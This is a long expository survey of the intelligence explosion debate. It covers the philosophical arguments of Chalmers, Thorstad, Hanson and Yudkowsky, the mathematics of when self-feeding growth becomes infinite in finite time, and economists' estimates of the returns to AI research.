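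Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces instruments and methods that help scientists do more science, yet in his view it advances at a steady pace, even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown enormously. The comparison is a serious one because science is a real feedback loop with a long record. But scientists have worked with much the same brains throughout, so the loop has not included improvements to the intelligence of the researchers. The number of scientists also depends on budgets and birth rates, whereas AI systems doing research could add to their own number by making themselves cheaper to run.

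The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether one machine could do all this by itself. In a debate with Yudkowsky that began as a series of blog posts, he argued that progress mostly consists of many small innovations that spread from one group to the next. A project that got slightly ahead would buy, sell and copy ideas like everyone else, so its rivals would keep up. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were excellent and the rest of the world adopted them, but his laboratory did not pull far ahead of everyone else.

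Yudkowsky replied that a few changes to the design of a mind can matter far more than many ordinary inventions, as the difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests. Much of this disagreement is about who would get ahead. Even if Hanson is right that AI systems all over the world would improve each other by sharing small innovations, there could still be an explosion, spread across the whole economy.

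Hanson later commented that the conclusion of Chalmers's paper was too weak to be interesting, because human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculated that three centuries of this would add 90 points, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

### Do the gains shrink?

Chalmers was disappointed that none of his 26 commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspected that the whole argument might depend on it. Twelve years later, David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, addressed it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will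 then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that growth like this would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. The second is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problems, not the people working on them, so replacing those people with AI would not remove the difficulty.

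The third and fourth reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The fifth is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

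Chalmers had anticipated the point about diminishing returns and called it perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In reply, he mainly cited Alan Turing, suggesting that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person was enough for Turing to invent the computer, when the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad has two good objections. First, the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not invent the computer.

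*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) offers better evidence for growth. In it, Yudkowsky put the question in terms of investment: an explosion occurs if cognitive effort put into improving cognition raises the returns on further effort of the same kind. Nobody could observe this in a machine, so he looked at human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. If the benefits of a better brain had fallen off steeply, natural selection should have stopped favoring larger brains. It didn't, and the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do seems far out of proportion to the difference between their brains.

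This example covers a much longer stretch of improvement than the story about Turing, though only below the human level, and it is evidence against any claim that returns to intelligence always collapse quickly. Some of the gap between humans and chimpanzees also comes from culture, which accumulated long after brains had stopped growing. And evolution never used the improved brains to design the next ones, so the example shows how useful intelligence is but not how hard it is for an intelligent system to design a more intelligent one.

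Thorstad's critics mostly accept that ideas get harder to find. One commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper pointed to a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in which growth accelerates towards infinity despite strongly diminishing returns. This can happen when AI can do most kinds of work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers, because the research workforce then grows faster than the problems get harder. According to another reply in that discussion, Thorstad never presents diminishing returns as decisive. He lists them as one of five reasons and asks for a strong argument on the other side.

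That reading of the paper seems right, but it makes the argument depend heavily on the first reason, the burden of proof. How extraordinary the growth would be depends on what one already assumes. Growth that would be extraordinary in an economy where humans do the research would be much less so in one where machines do it and their number can double in months, since standard growth models then predict acceleration for a wide range of assumptions. Ord adds that even shrinking gains can sum to infinity by a fixed date if each generation takes little enough time.

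*Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the hypothesis, instead separates a weak version from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If so, someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections to growth by many orders of magnitude and still expect machines to become much more capable than humans.

Others have argued from the historical record rather than from Good's premises. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that there had been no case of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. That fairly described the experiments he had in mind, but it is a weak argument against Good, who described what would happen after a machine surpassed humans at everything, including designing machines. No machine had done that, so both sides would have predicted no explosion.

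### What researchers think

In 2010 Chalmers complained that most of the discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. That has changed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

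Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (May 2026) reported that all but two of 25 AI experts had said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), the source of the figures, is more cautious. It reports that all but two of the researchers were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. Twenty of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but in 16 of the interviews researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth. These findings are compatible, since automated research could bring other dangers sooner without causing an explosion.

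The sample was small and far from random. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, ten of whom came through personal recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before a year of rapid progress.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If they are right, a machine could become a much better programmer without becoming a proportionately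 better designer of AI, and the proportionality thesis would fail at that point.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey of a broader sample by Grace and colleagues (2024). The median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent probability to explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. So most of them thought Good's "unquestionably" was much too strong, but few would have called the idea absurd. The respondents had no way of measuring the returns to intelligence either, so their answers are not evidence about those returns.

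### A question of units

Most of the dispute is about the proportionality thesis, which is hard to test because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore asks for a scale that fits our intuitions, but we can't tell by intuition what it means to be 10 per cent more intelligent than Turing.

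The evidence for diminishing returns also depends on how performance is measured. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022) on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

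El Louadi's figures have a different flaw, because he measures progress with a test that has a maximum score. He reports that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. Gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent, whether or not the systems are improving more slowly.

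The choice of units can even reverse the result. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of intelligence requires. If optimisation power rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence I, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If optimisation power still rises this way but recalcitrance instead falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. To support the assumption of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom imagined a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he said would roughly match the history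 of hardware and software.

Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant. The research needed to keep up Moore's law increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so he concludes that recalcitrance was rising. This is true if recalcitrance is measured as the effort per doubling. But each doubling added twice as many transistors to a chip as the one before. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over this period, so the research effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

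If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, Thorstad's correction would only lower Bostrom's exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and growth would still run away. If each doubling of that number added the same amount of intelligence, each step would have been harder than the last, and growth would eventually slow down. Thorstad's point about computers that are 33 million times more intelligent suggests that he has good reason to reject the first scale, but rejecting it doesn't establish the second.

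One way around the problem is to measure research directly. The dates on which successive generations of AI appear, and the amount of work that went into each, do not depend on the choice of units. The question is then whether research speeds up enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the outcome depend on a ratio between effects of this kind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to get.

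## When does growth that feeds on itself become infinite in finite time?

Suppose researchers agreed on a scale for machine capability and could measure how fast capability A rises at every level of A. Whether A would then become infinite by a fixed date is a mathematical question with an exact answer. The simplest case is the growth equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where the growth exponent p expresses how strongly the present level of A drives further growth. Economists derive p from the returns to research effort, but its consequences are the same wherever it comes from.

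### Solving the growth equation

The equation gives a speed for every level of A, so it also gives a time for every gain. At level A, capability rises by kA^p a year, and a small gain dA therefore takes dA/(kA^p) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to a later level A gives the length of the whole climb:

t = (A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (k(p − 1))

When p is exactly 1, the sum is log(A/A₀)/k instead. (All logarithms here are natural ones unless the text says otherwise.)

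What matters is the term A^(1−p). If p is below 1, this term grows without limit as A rises, and so does the time, which means that A never becomes infinite. The same is true at p = 1, because log(A/A₀) also grows without limit. But if p is above 1, the term shrinks towards zero as A rises, and the climb to any level, however high, takes less time than

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

A therefore passes every finite level before the date t*.

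For example, suppose A = 1 at the start and k = 0.5 per year. Then A is (1 + t/4)² when p = 0.5, e^(t/2) when p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/4)² when p = 1.5. The denominator of the last expression reaches zero at year four, so A grows without limit as t approaches that point.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
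| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After the first year, the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest, so the curves would be hard to distinguish with a rough measure of capability.

We also can't tell much about when growth becomes infinite just from knowing that the exponent is above 1. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked through the case where k and the starting level are both 1. He showed that an exponent of 2 then gives a singularity after one unit of time. With an exponent of 1.1 it takes ten units, and with 1.001 it takes a thousand.

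Uncertainty about p makes the date of a singularity hard to forecast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if p might lie anywhere near 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even if p is certainly above 1 and a singularity is therefore certain. Values barely above 1 give waits so long that they dominate the average. In one of the paper's illustrations, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance that the wait exceeds ten years.

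### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The speed of growth doesn't have to be a power of A. Let f(A) be any rule that gives the speed at each level. A small gain dA then takes dA/f(A) years, and the climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

This integral converges if its total settles at a finite number. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and mathematicians know it as the Osgood condition. If it holds and f(A) stays positive as A grows, A becomes infinite at t*. If the total grows without limit, A remains finite at all times.

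Growth faster than any exponential requires less. It is enough that the percentage growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually exceeds every fixed level. Some rules pass this weaker test and fail the blow-up condition, and the standard example is

dA/dt = A log A

If A grows at the rate A log A, it never becomes infinite in finite time, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows without limit, though very slowly. The exact solution is an exponential inside an exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t, where A₀ is the starting value. If A starts at 2 and time is in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, and it passes 10^100 before the end of year six.

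Moravec found that a small change, squaring the logarithm, makes A infinite in finite time again. With dA/dt = A(log A)² and the same starting value, this happens in less than 18 months.

A rule like A log A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than exponents above 1, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But if growth is continuous, only a narrow range of rules gives growth faster than exponential without a singularity. Slightly stronger feedback makes growth infinite in finite time, and if ideas get slightly harder to find, growth may be no faster than exponential.

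The blow-up condition also depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited range. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

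### Growth in steps

In a differential equation model of growth, every gain, however small, immediately starts producing further gains. In practice, a better training method speeds up research only after someone has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

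Growth that would otherwise become infinite in finite time stays finite if the feedback arrives only at fixed intervals. If dA/dt = A², with A = 1 at the start and time in years, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year. If the same feedback arrives only once a year, so that each year adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years.

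Growth cannot become infinite in finite time if each generation takes a fixed amount of time, however large the finite gain per generation. Only a finite number of generations fit between today and any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. The same is true if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum above zero.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous model in which AI labour today depends on the software of some months ago. With any fixed delay, however short, A no longer becomes infinite in finite time. Growth can still be very fast. With a delay of three months and illustrative values for the returns to research, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every six months. Their proof assumes that all the feedback is delayed, so a second feedback loop with no delay could still produce a singularity.

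What happens if the trips keep getting shorter? Ord answers with a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive trips. A becomes infinite by a fixed date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite number, and
- the gains in A add up to more than any finite number.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds that total plus its starting level, however many trips it makes. So both conditions are necessary. Together they are also sufficient, because infinitely many trips then finish before one fixed date, and their gains carry A past every level.

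Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The trips become arbitrarily short, but their total time has no limit, because the third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the fifth to eighth, the ninth to sixteenth, and so on. So there is no singularity, even if each trip multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth trip instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years, and a singularity arrives then even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

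A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't guarantee a singularity. In the yearly example above, A takes a year to double at first, but in the fifth year it doubles almost eleven times. The doubling time tends to zero while the generation time stays at one year, and A remains finite. Faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity is an unusual case in the continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the default when each pass through the feedback loop takes time.

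### Moore's law with machines doing the research

The best-known way to make generation times shrink is to let faster computers do the research that produces still faster computers. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that began modern AI research, put this into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counts intelligent machines as members of the computer science community. Let c be the size of the community, with c = 1 for the human one, and let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at a rate R adds machines:

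dc/dt = Rx

The community also makes computers cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to its size. Solomonoff set the rate so that a community of size 1 would double x every four years. Combining the two relations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, with a = 0.1733

For large c, this is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so c becomes infinite on a definite date for any positive R. If R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite after about 4½ years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth it takes about 21½ years, less than five times as long as at R = 1.

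Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He said this rested on faith in past performance once the known technologies ran out.

Ord retells the argument in a simpler form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then machines take over. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

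2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The generation times have a finite sum and the speed doubles without limit, so both conditions of the theorem hold. Yudkowsky had posted the same sum to a mailing list in 1996 and concluded that computer power would go to infinity four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness.

In this model, the twentieth doubling finishes two minutes before the end of year four, and the twenty-first takes one minute. For the model to hold in the real world, the machines would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them in that minute.

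In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked how much of this depends on exponential improvement. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies its computing power, V, so that V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady rate, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers instead add knowledge in proportion to their power, V becomes infinite on a fixed date.

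Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. Growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but it still becomes infinite in finite time if computing power rises as the square of knowledge. He suggested that the square could come from two linear effects, if knowledge raises both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

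The same contrast appears in generation times. Suppose again that the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, a hundred generations take about 10 years, a million take about 29, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, all of them together take about 3.3 years. For the total to be finite, speed doesn't have to double with each generation, but it has to increase by more than a fixed amount each time.

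### Improvements that come at random

In all these examples, improvements arrive on a fixed schedule, but discoveries are less predictable. Li and colleagues model each improvement as arriving after a random wait, which gets shorter on average as capability rises, and multiplying capability by some amount. The threshold is still p = 1. A singularity is certain if p is above 1, with chance affecting only its date, and impossible if p is 1 or less.

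However, it can change the date by a lot. In the main illustration, each improvement doubles capability, p is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average. Each later doubling takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so the expected time to infinity is 19 months. But there is a 5 per cent chance that it takes less than 10 months and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than 32. The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the singularity gets closer, so the remaining time can still easily be half or one and a half times its expected value. On these numbers, a government that needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95 per cent chance of being ready has to start while doublings still take 5.6 months, which is before the illustration begins.

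Recognising the acceleration also takes time. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial pace, and only has to decide whether progress is steady or accelerating at one known rate. In the same illustration, their bound implies that by the time the observer can decide with an error rate of at most 5 per cent, no more than about a quarter of the expected time is left. The warning comes earlier if progress consists of many small improvements. Real observers would know much less. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

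### Which scale?

Giving A a value requires choosing how to assign numbers to capabilities. In 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), measured chess programs in Elo points, the logarithmic ratings used for chess players, and argued that the programs had improved along a nearly straight line for over 30 years.

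Readers objected to the choice of scale. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) grants that an exponential version of the Elo scale makes identical predictions. The programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, which means their odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially, by about a third a year. Felten preferred Elo because chess federations had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because they use equal Elo intervals to divide human players into classes. Those are sensible reasons to rank chess players by Elo, but they give no reason to expect the ability to design AI to follow that scale.

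Felten used the chess record to argue against Good. Princeton CITP suggests that if designing machines is like chess, the rate at which intelligence improves might be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow only slightly faster than linearly. But if this intelligence is measured on a scale like Elo, converting it to a scale like the odds of winning turns dA/dt = log A into dB/dt = B log(log B), where B = e^A. On the new scale, the same machines improve faster than exponentially over the same period.

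Neither version becomes infinite. The two must agree on this because, as Ord points out, when a quantity grows past every limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. With p = 1.5 in the worked example, A is 1,600 at year 3.9 and log A is only 7.4, but both become infinite at year four. Choosing to measure A or log A can therefore change whether growth is "exponential", but not whether it ends in a singularity.

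The exception is a scale with a maximum, such as success rate. Suppose an AI makes an error in one task out of ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand, and finally none. The average number of tasks between errors goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises from 90 to 100 per cent. The infinity comes from the choice of measure. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early description had an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

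METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress, has a similar property. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. A model that never failed on the kind of tasks METR tests would have an infinite horizon. The model could still learn more slowly than a person or be less creative, because the tests don't measure those abilities.

Chess has a ceiling on both scales, because no player can do better than perfect play. To estimate it, Felten considered a program that chooses a wrong move 1 per cent of the time in games of 50 moves, which is one mistake every two games on average. Even if the program loses every game in which it errs and only draws the others, it scores about a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent, so it can't be more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Using an estimate of 3,600 points for perfect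 play, Felten expected progress to level off within a few years.

### What limits do to the curve

Intelligence in general may have ceilings too, and Ord lists several. Reasoning itself has limits, because even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data might each impose a lower ceiling.

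Resources are limited as well. The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it can't go faster than light. The volume within reach therefore grows at most as the cube of time, which corresponds to an exponent p of ⅔, so in the very long run resources can't even grow exponentially.

To include a ceiling in the equations, modellers subtract a term that is negligible at first and dominates later. For exponential growth, the usual choice is

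dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

When A is far below K, the second term has little effect and the curve looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero, so the whole curve is S-shaped. Adding a similar limiting term to growth with p above 1 keeps A from becoming infinite.

A model that wrongly predicts infinite capability can still be useful well below the real ceiling. In the worked example with p = 1.5, suppose capability cannot exceed a million times its starting level. Without a ceiling, the model has A at 100,000 about five days before the end of year four. Up to that point, a ceiling that slows growth gradually makes little difference, so the model describes nearly all of the four years and five of the six tenfold increases. If the ceiling is only three times the starting level, the model is already badly wrong by year two.

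The curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population is an example of such a partial fit, since it stopped matching the record decades before the date when it predicted an infinite population. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first, then gradually became faster than exponential, and accelerated again around 1700. So a hyperbola doesn't describe the earliest part of the record well either.

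A minimum generation time may matter sooner than any ceiling. Suppose that in the series of 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unaffected and take 46½ months, and after that there is one a month. At year four, speed is 64 times its starting level instead of infinite. At year five, it is 262,144 times. There is no longer a singularity, only exponential growth by a factor of about 4,000 a year.

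Ord thinks such a floor is particularly likely. Some loops are very fast, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold in seconds, but these improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would probably stop producing gains soon. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore sketches an explosion in stages. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens the loop, becomes a much steeper exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off below some ceiling.

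In the worked example with p = 1.5, a floor on the time per loop would make the model stop fitting well much earlier than the ceiling at a million did. If each trip around the loop takes at least three months and at most doubles A, the model fails when A is only about 22, shortly after year three. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times.

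## How large must the returns to AI research be for progress to sustain itself?

A growth exponent p above 1 leads to runaway growth in capability, but nobody can measure p for an AI that does all of its own research, because humans still do part of the work. Economists therefore derive p from two features already seen in human research: extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

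### Jones's equation for ideas

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of this in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the 20th century although the number of researchers grew exponentially. For AI, let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ = 0.6.

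The exponent β expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β = 0.5, the growth rate that a given staff can achieve halves each time A quadruples. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, mentions two easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

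With a fixed staff, growth slows whenever β is above zero. To keep A growing at a constant percentage rate, a laboratory has to hire fast enough that λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for example, efficiency can grow by 12 per cent a year only if the staff grows by 10 per cent a year.

### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed amount of computing power, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA in suitable units. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

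dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Economists usually express this comparison as a ratio, the returns to research r = λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is above 1 and stays there, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite in finite time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

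The threshold is r = 1. If AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency at r = 1 takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the doubling time stays the same.

Let λ be 0.6, and let the first doubling take a year. If β = 0.5, then r = 1.2, slightly above the threshold, and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If β = 0.75, then r = 0.8, slightly below it, and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before.

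| Increase in efficiency | Years needed if r = 1.2 | Years needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 8-fold | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 32-fold | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 11.2 | 64 |
| infinite | 15 | never |

The long-run difference between the two cases is enormous, but an observer would have trouble telling them apart for the first three years. Even in the runaway case, the doubling time takes about seven years to fall from twelve months to six, so passing the threshold need not cause a sudden jump.

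The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on λ. If r is still 1.2 and the first doubling still takes a year, A becomes infinite after about 9 years when λ = 1 and about 29 years when λ = 0.3.

The pace also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They expected the doubling time to fall to perhaps a month or two once AI could do all the research, because the chips that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This one-off speedup from a larger workforce would happen whether r was above or below 1.

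After such a speedup, even progress that is slowing down can be fast. Eth and Davidson consider a case where the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, with no duplicated effort. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three months. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall long before that, since it must reach zero when software gets as good as physics allows on the given chips.

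Jones's equation also treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. This weakness matters more for AI than for most industries. Tadepalli points out that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He thinks this is implausible, and his own model adds a second condition about how quickly AI learns to do new kinds of research tasks.

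### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. In Tadepalli's main estimate, AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. These correspond to logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07.

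Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates, including those in a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | What the estimate is based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
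| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, plus judgement | none given | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed computing power |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

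Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The six estimates in the table are not independent, since several draw on the same records of progress in computer vision. The ranges were also produced in different ways. Tadepalli calculated the one for chess from a standard error, whereas Eth and Davidson's is largely a judgement.

Chess has a long and clean record, but a chess program is a poor proxy for a language model. Computer vision is a closer one, but the vision studies measure how efficiently developers can train a system, while L = CA requires a measure of how efficiently it runs. Training and running efficiency often improve together, but not necessarily.

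Eth and Davidson began with figures like these and adjusted them upwards. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, which they thought might raise r by a factor of up to two. Software also gains abilities that no measure of efficiency captures, and they thought this might double r again. These adjustments gave a range of 1 to 4. They then halved it to 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing rapidly throughout the period they studied and may have caused some of the progress. Most people quote the range of 1 to 4, but only the halved range applies to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

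The denominator, growth in research effort, is no easier to measure. Ho and Whitfill object that counts of papers in one field miss ideas borrowed from other fields, and that counts of a laboratory's own staff leave out the academics whose work it uses. If outside research grew more slowly than the laboratories' staff, total research effort did too, and r is higher than staff counts suggest. But experiments also use chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a figure of about 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips. If research effort grew that fast, Tadepalli's estimate of r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.77.

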